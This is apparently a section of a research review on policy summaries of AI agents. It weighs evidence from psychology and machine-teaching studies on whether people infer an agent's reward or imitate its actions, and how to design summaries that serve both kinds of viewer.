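The first study also tested whether a summary chosen for reward inference helps people. One group saw demonstrations chosen by SCOT, the method that Lage and colleagues used for their reward summaries. Two other groups saw the same number of demonstrations, chosen to be less informative about the reward. Participants who saw SCOT's choices predicted 61% of the robot's routes correctly, compared with 65% and 67% in the other groups. The difference was not significant. Participants also tended to rate the more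 informative demonstrations as less informative.

Lee and colleagues suggest that two or three demonstrations were too few, and that people benefit from examples that a perfect learner would find redundant. It may also matter that only a third of the comments in this study resembled reward inference. The result agrees with the grid experiment, where the reward summary did not help even the people who inferred a reward. In the second study, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations got 46% of the hardest tests right, compared with 34% for people who had started with easier demonstrations and worked up. On easier tests, the second group tended to do better. People seem to have done best on tests that resembled their examples, which Lee and colleagues take as a possible sign of imitation.

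In Narayan's 2025 study, 25 participants had to explain their answers while learning about two simulated robots, so the study did not rely on what they remembered afterwards. Two coders sorted 363 explanations. Fifteen participants mostly reasoned about rewards and costs. Two mostly imitated, including one who "simply followed the demonstration". Four restated the task, three mainly described how confident or confused they were, and one fitted no category. The participants who reasoned about rewards predicted better than the imitators, but this is weak evidence because there were only two imitators. Having to give reasons may also have made participants think harder about the robots' rewards.

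Reward inference was thus the more common strategy in these later studies, which all used small grids with visible goals. The results agree with what Lage and colleagues found in their own grid, but they don't show how people reason about agents whose actions have less obvious effects. Later attempts to fit demonstrations more closely to people also assumed that people infer rewards. In their 2024 study, Lee and colleagues adapted the demonstrations to each person's current beliefs about the reward, which reduced the reward lost through people's wrong answers by 43%. They did not give anyone a summary chosen for imitation.

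## What decides whether a person infers a goal or copies an action?

People seem to infer a goal when one readily explains what they see, and to copy the action when none does. The effort of inferring a goal could also matter, but a 2025 experiment that tested this found no sign of it. Nearly all the evidence comes from psychology studies of how people learn from one another. The participants were not looking at policy summaries, so the results apply to summaries only by analogy.

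### Goal inference as planning in reverse

The psychological theory behind the reward-inferring viewer is that people understand an action by working out which goal would have made it sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, turned this theory into a calculation. An observer gives each possible goal a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment}).$$

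The observer gets the first factor on the right by working out what an agent with that goal would do, allowing for some mistakes. To predict the agent's next actions, the observer averages the plans for all the goals, weighting each plan by the probability of its goal.

Suppose a viewer of the corridor agent considers two goals, the blue cell and the right-hand wall, and thinks them equally likely. The viewer expects any agent to take its best action 90% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time. Seeing the agent go right in cell 3 doesn't change the viewer's probabilities, because both goals lie that way. The agent is 18 times as likely to stay in cell 4 if its goal is the blue cell, so seeing it stay there raises the probability of that goal to 95%. The viewer then expects the agent to go *left* in cell 6 with a probability of 86%.

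Baker and colleagues tested their models with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, which they described to participants as an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each of three goals was while the alien was still on its way. If the alien walked around a wall and ignored a gap that led straight to one of the goals, people rated that goal as less likely. The best model, which allows the goal to change along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings. But a rule based only on the alien's latest move reached 0.96. The rule failed mainly when the latest move suited two goals equally well and the earlier path favoured one of them.

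The third experiment is the closest to a policy summary. Baker and colleagues showed 23 people up to four complete paths by the same alien and left the paths on the screen. People then judged whether the alien would take a direct route from a new starting point or detour through a point that might have been an intermediate goal. They expected the detour when the alien's earlier paths had bent in open space, but not when those paths had bent to avoid a wall.

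The earlier paths ran through a common point in both cases, so a viewer who only copied routes would have expected the detour each time. The result is therefore evidence of goal inference, although Baker and colleagues did not include a model of imitation in their comparison. Their best model, which allows one intermediate goal, had a correlation of 0.96 with people's judgements. The latest-move rule, extended to make such predictions, had a correlation of 0.54.

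However, participants already knew that the alien was an intelligent being and could easily guess how it moved. Baker and colleagues note that their models also started with this knowledge. The experiments show that people can infer goals very well under these conditions, but they don't show whether people would do so if the agent's actions had unfamiliar effects.

### Judging a new case by old ones

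The psychology behind the imitating viewer comes from research on how people categorize things. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people classify a new item by recalling similar items they have seen. Most rival theories assumed that people also form a general impression of each category, such as an average member. In four experiments with geometric shapes and drawings of faces, their theory, an early exemplar theory, predicted people's choices better than theories that add up the evidence from each feature separately.

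In the theory, two items have a similarity between 0 and 1 on each feature, and their overall similarity is the product of these numbers. The evidence for a category is the new item's total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to all remembered items. Because the similarities are multiplied, a single important difference can outweigh many resemblances. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which looks like a person in many ways, but nobody classifies it as one.

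One can apply the theory to a policy summary by treating states as items and actions as categories. Suppose a viewer has to predict the treatment for a new patient, and each blood measurement that differs from an example's halves the similarity. An example that differs in one measurement has a similarity of 0.5, and an example that differs in three has a similarity of 0.125, for a total of 0.625. Two examples that each differ in two measurements have a total of only 0.5. A close match and a distant one therefore count for more than two intermediate ones, even though each pair has four differences in total. The RBF kernel in the simulated imitating viewer has the same property, because it also multiplies one factor per feature.

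Medin and Schaffer also account for attention, much as the length scales do in the simulated viewer. Someone who suspects that colour determines the category may remember little about shape, so items that differ only in shape will seem nearly identical to them.

### Planning and habit

These two theories describe how people infer goals and how they copy actions, but neither predicts which of the two a given person will do. A more developed theory covers a related choice, how animals and people select their own actions. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, distinguish two systems in the brain. The *model-based* system plans by predicting the consequences of each action step by step. The *model-free* system stores a single value for each action, learned from past rewards, and keeps no record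 of what the reward was.

Researchers can tell the systems apart by changing the value of a reward. They train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive, for example by feeding the rats beforehand. Moderately trained rats press less, which suggests they were pressing to get the food. Rats with much more training keep pressing out of habit. But if the rats choose between two actions that lead to different foods, they still consider the food's value even after long training.

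Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by proposing that the brain relies on whichever system estimates an action's value with less uncertainty. Planning uses limited experience well, but each further step adds some error. Stored values take more experience to become accurate, but the brain can look them up without further calculation. Planning therefore dominates early in training, and habit can take over later, especially for actions several steps from the reward.

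When people observe others, copying an action is like habit and inferring a goal is like planning. Copying is simple and does not require knowing what actions do. A summary contains very few examples, which should favour goal inference if the viewer knows how the agent's world works. Copying should become more attractive if the viewer has to plan many steps ahead to make a prediction.

The comparison can also mislead, because it involves two kinds of familiarity. Rats fall back on habit as a task becomes familiar, whereas Lage and colleagues suggested that people imitate when a domain is unfamiliar. These claims don't conflict, because the rats were familiar with the task from repeating one action many times. A viewer who is familiar with a domain knows what each of the agent's actions does, and it is hard to infer a goal without this knowledge.

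### Relying on the strategy that works

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, tested whether people switch between copying and goal inference. Participants watched another person play three slot machines that paid out green, red or blue tokens. Only one colour was valuable at a time, and it changed without warning. The player always knew the valuable colour, but participants did not. Each machine displayed its chances of paying out each colour. Participants watched on two thirds of the trials and played on the rest. They never saw how much a token was worth, so they had to learn from the player's choices.

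One machine was unavailable on each trial, so the researchers could distinguish *imitation* from *emulation*, which in psychology means inferring someone's goal and then finding one's own way to reach it. Suppose green is valuable but the best machine for green is unavailable, so the player picks the second-best. If the best machine is available on the participant's turn, an emulator will use it, and an imitator will repeat the player's choice.

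The researchers made emulation less reliable by making the machines more alike. In the easy blocks, a machine's chances of paying out the three colours were 75%, 20% and 5%. In the hard blocks, they were 50%, 30% and 20%. The best machine for green beat the next best by only 20 percentage points instead of 55, so even someone who knew the player wanted green was less certain what to choose, although the player's behavior was just as consistent as before. To make imitation less reliable, the researchers changed the valuable colour five times in a block of 30 trials instead of once, so the player's past choices soon went out of date.

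Charpentier and colleagues then fitted a model that runs emulation and imitation side by side, tracks how certain each strategy's predictions are, and gives more weight to the more reliable one. It correctly predicted 76.5% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with about 68% for emulation alone and 71% for imitation alone. The study had 30 participants, who made their choices in a brain scanner. A second study, with 30 new people and a preregistered analysis, gave similar results.

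In the first study, the model gave emulation an average weight of 0.60 when the conditions favoured it most and 0.47 when they favoured it least. In the second, the weights were 0.55 and 0.43. These numbers are weak evidence on their own, because they come from a model that already assumes reliability matters. The researchers also compared the emulation-only and imitation-only models in each condition, which avoids this problem. The emulation-only model fitted better in all the easy blocks, however often the valuable colour changed. In the hard blocks, the imitation-only model fitted better when the valuable colour was stable, and the two models fitted about equally well when it changed often. This suggests that people emulated whenever it was easy, and that the reliability of imitation mattered only when emulation was hard.

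The weights also varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 0.29 within each condition, about twice the average shift between conditions. Knowing how clear an agent's goal is would therefore not let a designer predict with much confidence how a particular viewer will reason.

The final version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), describes people as giving control to the most reliable strategy. Activity in several brain areas, including the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, rose and fell with the reliability of emulation. The second study found no signal for the reliability of imitation in the brain areas where the first study had found one. The brain data therefore fit a simpler rule, in which people monitor whether a goal explains the actions they see, and copy those actions when it does not.

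Two other studies reached opposite conclusions about which strategy people use, possibly because they differed in what participants could infer. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), 43 people watched agents choose between slot machines that gave out different foods. Participants could not see the foods, but they had already learned what each agent liked. One agent shared their tastes and the other had opposite tastes. A model that infers which foods each machine gives explained participants' choices better than an imitation model did, even one that could reverse the choices of the agent with opposite tastes.

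*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) used abstract symbols that won or lost points. In their best model, seeing someone choose a symbol raises its value for the observer, as a small reward would. In experiments with 24 and 44 people, and again in data from 302, this model outperformed one that infers the other person's preferences. The foods gave observers something to reason about beyond the choices themselves, whereas knowing that someone prefers a symbol adds almost nothing to knowing that they tend to choose it.

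### Does effort matter?

Someone might also copy because inferring a goal is too much work. Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022), in *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, propose that people have several ways to learn from others, and that the more flexible ones take more computation. A learner can copy an action, infer how valuable each action is, or infer the rewards and beliefs behind it. In the corridor, the learner could come away with "go right in cell 3", "right is better than left in cell 3" or "blue is good". If someone repaints the corridor so that cell 1 is blue, only "blue is good" is still useful, but it takes the most work to learn and apply. Wu and colleagues also suggest that people can move information between these forms.

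If people weigh the effort of inferring a goal against the benefit, they should try harder to infer it when more is at stake. *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) tested this with a fishing game based on the slot-machine task. Three boats caught three kinds of fish, only one of which was valuable at a time. Participants saw which fish each boat tended to catch, and learned which kind was valuable by watching a mentor who always knew. In half of the blocks, called "festival days", the valuable fish was worth ten times as much. The researchers used simulations to choose how often the valuable fish changed, so that emulation would have the greatest advantage over imitation.

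Each block began with a sequence designed to reveal which strategy a person was using. Suppose trout is valuable, and the red boat catches trout 80% of the time and perch 20%, the blue boat catches mostly perch and some carp, and the green boat catches mostly carp and some trout.

1. The mentor can use green or blue, and picks green. If perch were valuable, blue would have been better, so the valuable fish must be trout or carp.
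2. The mentor can use red or blue, and picks red. Red never catches carp and blue sometimes does, so the valuable fish must be trout.
3. The mentor can again use green or blue, and again picks green.
4. The participant chooses between red and green.

An emulator picks red over green because red has an 80% chance of catching trout and green has a 20% chance. An imitator picks green because the mentor chose it twice and most recently. The valuable fish may have changed since the mentor's last choice, but allowing for this doesn't change the emulator's decision. If the valuable fish has an 80% chance of staying the same from one trial to the next, the emulator is still 89% sure after step 3 that it is trout.

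Levy and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed data from 226, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks or seemed to respond at random and losing a few records to a server fault. On the test trials, people made the emulator's choice 62% of the time on average. Their behavior was best fitted by a mixture of emulation and *one-step imitation*, which repeats the mentor's last choice if it is available. When the mixture was fitted with separate weights for each type of day, the weight on emulation was 0.64 on ordinary days and 0.63 on festival days. The test trials also showed no effect of the stakes (p = 0.842).

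The estimate's standard error implies that raising the stakes tenfold changed the odds of an emulator's choice by at most about a quarter in either direction, or five or six percentage points from a starting point of 62%. The stakes may still have had a small effect, but people did not reserve goal inference for when it paid most.

Effort may still matter, because goal inference may have been easy in this game. Levy and colleagues point out that planning usually takes effort because people have to learn how the world works and then search through possible actions. Here participants could see what each boat caught and had to plan only one step. They had to infer only which of three fish the mentor wanted, and people may make such simple inferences without effort. Baker and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months expected a moving shape to take an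 efficient route to its goal, even after the obstacles had changed. Levy and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a more complex reward or less obvious effects of each action.

Imitating an action may not be easier than inferring its goal. In studies that compare humans with other primates, the other primates mostly emulate, and only humans copy actions in fine detail. But this may not apply to a summary viewer, who copies by choosing one of a few labels rather than by reproducing complicated movements.

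Levy and colleagues suggest that people in their experiment mainly tried to infer the mentor's goal, and repeated the last choice when their attention lapsed or the mentor's behavior made no sense to them. This explanation is close to the one based on reliability. They think it less likely that people weigh drawbacks against benefits only when learning by themselves.

### From learning tasks to policy summaries

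If this explanation also holds for summaries, viewers should infer a reward when they know what the agent's actions do and can recognise a likely goal. They should copy when they can't foresee the actions' effects or when no goal seems to fit. The gridworld and the HIV simulator differ in this way, and people described imitating far more often in the HIV simulator.

The reliability of copying should matter too. The agent's policy doesn't change during a summary, so its past choices don't go out of date as they did in the slot-machine task. But copying can be unreliable if the agent often acts differently in similar states, as it can on neighbouring tiles of the random grid. In the HIV simulator, copying was easy and worked well for the simulated viewer.

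A summary of a faulty agent might make people more likely to copy. In the corridor with the fault in cell 2, for example, a viewer who finds that no colour preference explains the agent's moves may stop looking for a goal and expect the agent to repeat what it did.

The reliability and effort accounts have different practical implications. If people copy to save effort, a designer could encourage reward inference by paying viewers more or stressing that the agent's mistakes are dangerous. If they copy because they can't find a goal that works, incentives will do little, and it would be more useful to explain what each drug does and which blood measurements are healthy. The evidence so far favours giving viewers explanations, but it comes from games in which the effects of each action were already clear.

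The slot-machine and fishing tasks differ most from viewing a summary in what people are trying to do. In those tasks, people watched someone else in order to make better choices themselves. Najar and colleagues found that people copied a skilled demonstrator, who picked the better symbol 80% of the time, but largely ignored an unskilled one, who picked it only 20% of the time. This makes sense for someone trying to win points. But the viewer of a summary has to predict the agent's actions whether they are good or bad, so the agent's poor choices matter as much to the prediction as its good ones.

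Copying also works differently in a summary than in the slot-machine and fishing tasks, where an imitator repeats a recent choice from the same small set of options. An imitating viewer of a summary has to decide which of many states is most similar to a new one, as in exemplar theory, and none of the experiments with those tasks measured how people do that. People may also use one-step imitation partly because a long series of choices is hard to remember. A summary that stays on the screen has no most recent choice, and its viewer can go back and check whether a suspected goal fits every example.

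People in the learning tasks also had dozens of trials to find out whether their strategy was working. Long experience can even make the two strategies harder to tell apart. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) simulated learners that explored a grid for ten episodes alongside an expert. The learners never tried to infer the expert's goals. Some simply moved towards the expert, and others gave extra value to actions they had seen the expert take. Most still ended up with action values closer to the expert's than those of learners who had explored alone, because following the expert had led them to the same rewards. The viewer of a summary does not act in the agent's world, so they can't come to understand the agent's goal by copying it in this way.

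The third maze experiment by Baker and colleagues avoids several of these problems, since its participants predicted someone else's path from examples that stayed in view. But it presented every alien as intelligent and used a world in which anyone could foresee the effect of a move. For a more direct test, researchers could show everyone the same 12 patients from the HIV simulator and tell only half of the viewers what the drugs do and which measurements are healthy. If reward inference were more common in the informed group, that would show that knowledge of the agent's world affects how people reason from a summary.

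## Can one summary serve both kinds of viewer?

One summary can serve both kinds of viewer if the examples that reveal the agent's reward are also good examples to copy. Cells 3, 4 and 5 form such a summary in the corridor, because they let both viewers predict the agent's actions in all the remaining cells. In a larger world, a short summary may have to favour one kind of viewer. A designer who doesn't know how people will reason then has to decide which kind to favour, at the risk that the other will make mistakes.

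### Weighing viewers by how common they are

Suppose a share *p* of the viewers imitate and the rest infer a reward. The expected accuracy of a summary is then the average of the two viewers' accuracies, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. Lage and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they published the accuracies it needs for the summaries they showed to people. Over all unseen states in the HIV simulator, the expected accuracies are

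$$\text{imitation summary: } 0.89p + 0.44(1-p) = 0.44 + 0.45p,$$
$$\text{reward summary: } 0.76p + 0.91(1-p) = 0.91 - 0.15p.$$

The reward summary is better until *p*, the share of viewers who imitate, reaches about 0.78, above which the imitation summary is better.

The break-even point depends on how much each viewer loses from a mismatch. Let *a* be the accuracy that an imitating viewer loses by seeing the reward summary, and *b* the accuracy that a reward-inferring viewer loses by seeing the imitation summary. The imitation summary is better on average when

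$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

In the HIV simulator, *a* is 13 percentage points and *b* is 47, so imitators would have to outnumber reward-inferring viewers by 3.6 to 1 before the imitation summary was the better choice. The table gives the same calculation for the grid and for the nine states on which Lage and colleagues tested people. All its entries are calculated from their published figures.

| | HIV, all unseen states | HIV, test states | Grid, all unseen states | Grid, test states |
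|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating viewer's loss from the reward summary (*a*) | 13 points | 33 points | 39 points | 67 points |
| Reward-inferring viewer's loss from the imitation summary (*b*) | 47 points | 44 points | 71 points | 78 points |
| Break-even share of imitators | 78% | 57% | 65% | 54% |
| Lower of the two accuracies, imitation summary | 44% | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Lower of the two accuracies, reward summary | 76% | 33% | 24% | 11% |

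The break-even point is lower on the HIV test states because the researchers picked states where a mismatch would show. That choice more than doubled the imitating viewer's loss and hardly changed the inverse-planning viewer's. A designer who cares about everyday predictions should use the figures for all states, and one who cares about a few critical situations should measure the losses in those situations.

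The HIV result for all states also depends on the caption of the original table, which may have the row and column labels swapped. If it does, the break-even share for all states in the HIV simulator falls from 78% to 25%, while the share in the grid falls only from 65% to 61%. The share for the HIV test states stays at 57% because both mismatched viewers scored 33% there.

The share of imitators is also uncertain. In the HIV experiment, 78% of participants described imitation, only one clearly inferred rewards, and the rest gave unclear accounts. If everyone who didn't describe imitation was inferring rewards, the share of imitators is almost exactly at the break-even point, and the two summaries would do about equally well. If the participants with unclear accounts were guessing, the choice of summary makes no difference to them. Among the others, 98% imitated, and the imitation summary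 does better, by 88% to 76%.

In the grid, 11 people described imitation and 20 described reward inference. Nobody could classify the reasoning of the rest, and the choice of summary depends on it. If they were guessing, *p* is 35% and the reward summary wins by 67% to 35%. If they were all imitating, *p* is 73% and the imitation summary wins by 52% to 42%. Among the people whom Narayan classed as imitating or inferring rewards, *p* is about 12%, but that study used small grids and is weak evidence about a domain like HIV treatment.

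### Guarding against the worst case

A designer who can't estimate *p* can instead compare the summaries by their worst-case accuracy, meaning the lower of the two viewers' accuracies, and choose the summary where it is higher. In the HIV simulator, that is the reward summary, with a worst-case accuracy of 76% over all unseen states against 44% for the imitation summary. (If the caption is wrong, these two figures are swapped.) The reward summary is also better in the grid, but only by 24% to 20%, and random guessing gets 20%, so neither grid summary is safe to show to a viewer of unknown type.

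Zhu and colleagues describe both approaches in their overview of machine teaching, where the problem is a teacher who must give the same examples to a whole class. In the notation for summaries, with $P(m)$ as the probability that a viewer reasons according to model *m*, the average objective is

$$\max_{T \subseteq D,\; |T| = k}\; \sum_m P(m)\, \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, m),\, \pi^*\big),$$

and the worst-case objective is

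$$\max_{T \subseteq D,\; |T| = k}\; \min_m\, \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, m),\, \pi^*\big).$$

The average objective needs a list of viewer models and a probability for each. The worst-case objective needs only the list, but one very unusual model on it can determine the whole summary. Neither objective ensures that the summary works for a viewer whose reasoning is missing from the list.

Both objectives also need ρ to be the same measure for every viewer. Lage and colleagues used a different ρ for each of their two extraction methods, so a designer would have to score both viewers by accuracy or both by value difference.

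Even with a common scale, the worst-case rule can base the choice entirely on a viewer who does badly with every summary, as the imitating viewer does in the grid. One remedy is to measure how much accuracy each viewer loses compared with a summary matched to them, and to choose the summary with the smallest maximum loss. By this standard the reward summary is the safer choice in the grid, with a maximum loss of 39 points against 71.

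A designer can also show each viewer one of the two summaries at random. If 61% of viewers in the grid saw the imitation summary, both kinds of viewer would average 48%, twice the guarantee of the better single summary. This helps only on average, since any one person could still get a summary that didn't suit them.

### Building a joint summary

So far the designer has had to choose between two summaries that were each made for one viewer. A joint summary would be made for both from the start. The obvious place to start is with the random trajectories that Lage and colleagues used as filler, which a designer could replace with pairs that help an imitating viewer. If $C(T)$ stands for the class of rewards that a summary leaves possible, and $C(\pi^*)$ for the class of the whole policy, the problem is

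$$\max_{T \subseteq D}\; \text{accuracy}\big(\hat{\pi}(T, \text{imitation}),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k \text{ and } C(T) = C(\pi^*).$$

In the corridor with three pairs and colour as the only feature of the reward, any single pair satisfies the condition on $C$. If the program picks *right in cell 3*, the greedy method for imitation can then add cells 5 and 4, which gives the summary that serves both viewers perfectly.

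If the program picks *right in cell 1* first, the imitating viewer can get at most three out of four, whatever the other two pairs are. The reward-inferring viewer learns the same from either starting pair. So when several sets of pairs reveal the reward equally well, the program should compare how well the imitating viewer can still do with each before choosing one.

The two viewers' needs conflict if the reward-inferring viewer thinks the agent might also care about the cell number. That viewer needs cells 1 and 7, which leaves one of the summary's three places. Cell 2 or cell 6 is the best choice for it, and the imitating viewer then gets three of the four unseen cells right (75%), compared with an average of 65% for a random third pair. Serving both viewers perfectly takes five pairs (cells 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7), as many as the two separate summaries have together. A joint summary can be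 shorter when more of the examples are useful to both viewers.

A single summary probably can't serve both kinds of viewer well in the random grid. SCOT needed an average of 17 pairs for the grids of the same size that Brown and Niekum tested, so a budget of 24 may leave a few pairs for the imitating viewer. But that viewer reached only 63% even when all 24 pairs were chosen for it. The HIV simulator is more promising, since the imitating viewer already reaches 76% with a reward summary, if the caption is right.

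The pairs added for the imitator may also affect the viewer who infers the reward. They can only help the strict viewer that SCOT assumes, but a maximum-entropy viewer matches feature counts over the whole summary, so the extra pairs could make its reward estimate less accurate. Two-step trajectories might be a reasonable compromise between isolated steps and long runs, but the program should check the finished summary against both simulated viewers.

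Nobody appears to have built or tested a summary for both kinds of viewer. In the earlier abstract by Lage and colleagues, the summaries that worked despite a mismatch were each chosen for a single viewer. Larian and colleagues vary the environments and the types of feedback, but their learner always infers rewards.

### What happens when learners differ

The closest thing to a joint summary that has been tested is in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021). The learners all infer a reward from the same demonstration but differ in what their actions do, how heavily they discount the future, or which features they use. Each learner then plans its own behavior using the reward it inferred. Melo and Lopes prove that if two learners need to behave differently under the true reward, no common demonstration will in general teach both. In one of their examples,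 one learner can hold a toothbrush and toothpaste together and another can't, so they must do the steps differently.

Viewers of a summary are easier to serve together because they are all trying to predict the same agent. An example that helps one viewer also shows the correct action to the others. A long enough summary would serve everyone, so the viewers' needs conflict only when space is limited.

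When a common demonstration can't teach everyone perfectly, Melo and Lopes's JointTeach method looks for the one with the smallest total loss, which is the average objective with equal weights. In six simulated settings, they compared it with demonstrations chosen as if every learner were the same. It did better than the best of these in four settings and equally well in the other two. In randomly generated worlds, its average loss in value was 2.0, compared with 4.1 and 4.4 for the alternatives, and it showed no more states than they did. This is encouraging for joint summaries, but the teacher knew every learner exactly and none of the learners imitated.

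A compromise can require many examples if it has to be precise. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) studies the worst-case objective with learners who fit a line and pull its slope towards zero. When the right slope is 1, the point at *x* = 1, *y* = 2 gives a learner with a pull of 1 the right slope, but gives a learner with a pull of 2 a slope of two thirds. Raising the point to *y* = 2.4 gives them slopes of 1.2 and 0.8, so the worst error falls from a third to a fifth. By the paper's formula, if *x* can't exceed 1, it takes four points to bring both learners within 0.1 of the right slope and 49 to bring them within 0.01, and no finite number of points teaches both exactly.

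The number of examples depends on how different the most extreme learners are, and adding learners between them does not increase it. For a summary, this suggests that a designer need not model every degree of imitation, as long as the modelled viewers include the extremes. This is only an analogy, because the learners in the class differ in one number, while imitation and reward inference are different procedures. The same limitation applies to *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Kamalaruban, Singla and colleagues, 2019), where students differ in starting knowledge and learning speed.

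*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) finds that a teacher needs a good estimate of how fast the learner learns much more than a good estimate of what the learner knows at the start. No comparable ranking exists for the things one might estimate about viewers of summaries, such as their type of reasoning, the features they use and how quickly similarity fades.

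Viewers who infer a reward may well benefit from help with the features it depends on. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define the *teaching risk*, which measures how poor a policy could be and still look optimal to a learner who lacks some of the features behind the true reward. They propose that the teacher reduce this risk by changing which features the learner considers. Similarly, a viewer who can't tell two colours of tile apart may gain more from a legend than from better examples.

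### Viewers who fit neither model

The calculations above assume that each viewer is only one type, but a person may imitate in one state and reason about goals in the next. Narayan classed people by their most common type of explanation, so someone counted as reward-inferring may have imitated some of the time. If people switch at random, the average objective still works, with *p* as the share of predictions they make by imitation. The worst case doesn't change either, because a mixture of two accuracies can't be lower than both. But people may instead imitate when a very similar example is available and infer a goal when none is. They could then do better than either model predicts.

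People may also plan only a little way ahead. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) introduced *receding-horizon* IRL, in which the learner looks for a reward that explains the demonstrated behavior, assuming the demonstrator plans a fixed number of steps ahead. A horizon of zero amounts to imitation, and an unlimited horizon is ordinary IRL. In one experiment, learners saw four demonstrated paths on a 30-by-30 grid and were then tested from two new starting points and with the goal in a new place. The learner with a horizon of zero never reached the goal. With a horizon of one step, it reached the goal every time but hit seven obstacles in total. With six steps it hit four, and with 45 it hit none. A designer could add viewers with horizons of one or two steps to the list of models to check that a joint summary also works for people between the two extremes.

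The main difficulty is that people did much worse than either simulated viewer with a matched summary, so their losses from a mismatch may be very different from those in the table. In the grid, people who described reward inference did about as well with either summary. If that were true in general, *b* would be close to zero, and the imitation summary would be the better choice even if only a few viewers benefited from it.

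The human scores average over real viewers, whatever mixture of reasoning they used, so we don't need to estimate *p* to use them. People did better with the imitation summary in the HIV simulator and about equally well with either summary in the grid. On that evidence, the imitation summary is the better single choice, even though the simulations over all states make the reward summary look safer. The human scores come from a single experiment, but they are the only ones that reflect how people actually reason.

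## Can quizzing the viewer, or describing the agent in words, replace the assumption?

Neither quizzing the viewer nor describing the agent in words has replaced the assumption so far. Existing quizzes measure what a viewer believes about the agent, but choosing the next example still requires an assumption about how the viewer will learn from it. A written description spares the viewer some reasoning, but the viewer still has to work out which action it implies in each state. Both methods can correct some wrong guesses about the viewer, which a fixed summary cannot.

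### Choosing examples from the viewer's answers

Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS; Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) alternates between asking viewers to predict a robot's actions and showing them examples. It needs a list of candidate policies that includes the robot's real one. PPS estimates how strongly the viewer believes that each candidate is the real policy, starting with equal belief in all of them. It then repeats four steps.

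1. Ask a short quiz. Each question shows a state and asks what the robot will do there. The program picks the state where the answer should reveal most about which candidate the viewer has in mind.
2. Find the candidate that best fits the answers, and raise the viewer's estimated belief in it.
3. Update the *probability of comprehension*, which is the chance that the viewer takes in an example correctly. It starts at 0.5 and then equals the share of questions the viewer has answered correctly so far.
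4. Show a few examples. The program picks them greedily, each time taking the one that should most increase the viewer's belief in the real policy.

The first step measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If *h* is the candidate the viewer uses to answer and *a* is the answer, the program asks about the state

$$s_q = \arg\min_{s}\; H(h \mid a;\, s).$$

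Suppose there are two candidate policies for the corridor agent, walking to blue and walking to the right-hand wall. A question about cell 6 can show which one the viewer believes, while a question about cell 2 can't, because both policies go right there. Cell 6 also makes a good example to show the viewer, since *left in cell 6* rules out the wall. If the viewer gives each candidate a probability of 0.5 and has a 0.5 chance of taking in the example, the program calculates that their expected belief in the real policy will rise to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

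The program changes its estimate of the viewer's belief more gradually in response to quiz answers. With the settings that Qian and colleagues used, each quiz moves the estimate a third of the way towards certainty in the best-fitting candidate. With 24 candidates, three quizzes that all point to the same one raise the estimated belief in it from 4% to 72%. Because the fraction stays the same however many quizzes came before, the estimate can follow a viewer who is learning, but it never quite settles for a viewer who is torn between two policies.

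The probability of comprehension scales the expected benefit of every possible example by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which example ranks highest at a given moment. It only affects the program's estimate of how much the viewer has learned afterwards. A viewer who keeps answering incorrectly will therefore see more examples of the kind PPS already favours, even if the problem is that those examples don't suit the way the viewer reasons.

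### How well it worked

Qian and colleagues tested PPS on two robots in 10-by-10 grids. One went to the nearest odd-numbered door in a room and had to enter it facing forwards. The other carried out up to four rescue tasks in a fixed order, such as putting out a fire and delivering a first-aid kit. The candidates were the 32 possible sets of doors for the first robot and the 24 possible task orders for the second.

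With simulated users, PPS estimated beliefs acceptably after about three quizzes of four questions each. Some of these users started out almost knowing the real policy, and others started out convinced of a very different one. After the robot's policy changed, a simulated user also learned the new policy faster from PPS than from a baseline that ignored the user's beliefs. But every simulated user learned from examples by the same rule that PPS assumes. The extraction and reconstruction models therefore matched in that respect, so the simulations can't show how PPS would do with a viewer who imitates.

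Qian and colleagues next tested PPS with 33 people recruited online. They told participants each robot's objective, which corresponded to one of the candidate policies, and checked whether PPS could identify that policy from three quizzes.

| | Rescue | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate policies | 24 | 32 |
| People whose policy PPS identified | 12 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| People for whom it chose a near-identical policy | 7 | 12 |
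| Share of states where that policy acts the same | 95.81% | 96.47% |
| Correct identifications expected from guessing | about 1.4 | about 1 |

PPS did far better than guessing in the rescue task. In navigation, it barely beat guessing on exact matches, although it often came close. It isn't clear how much of the weak navigation result was due to the program. Some people's answers did not fit the objective they had been told, so the "correct" policy may not have been the one they had in mind.

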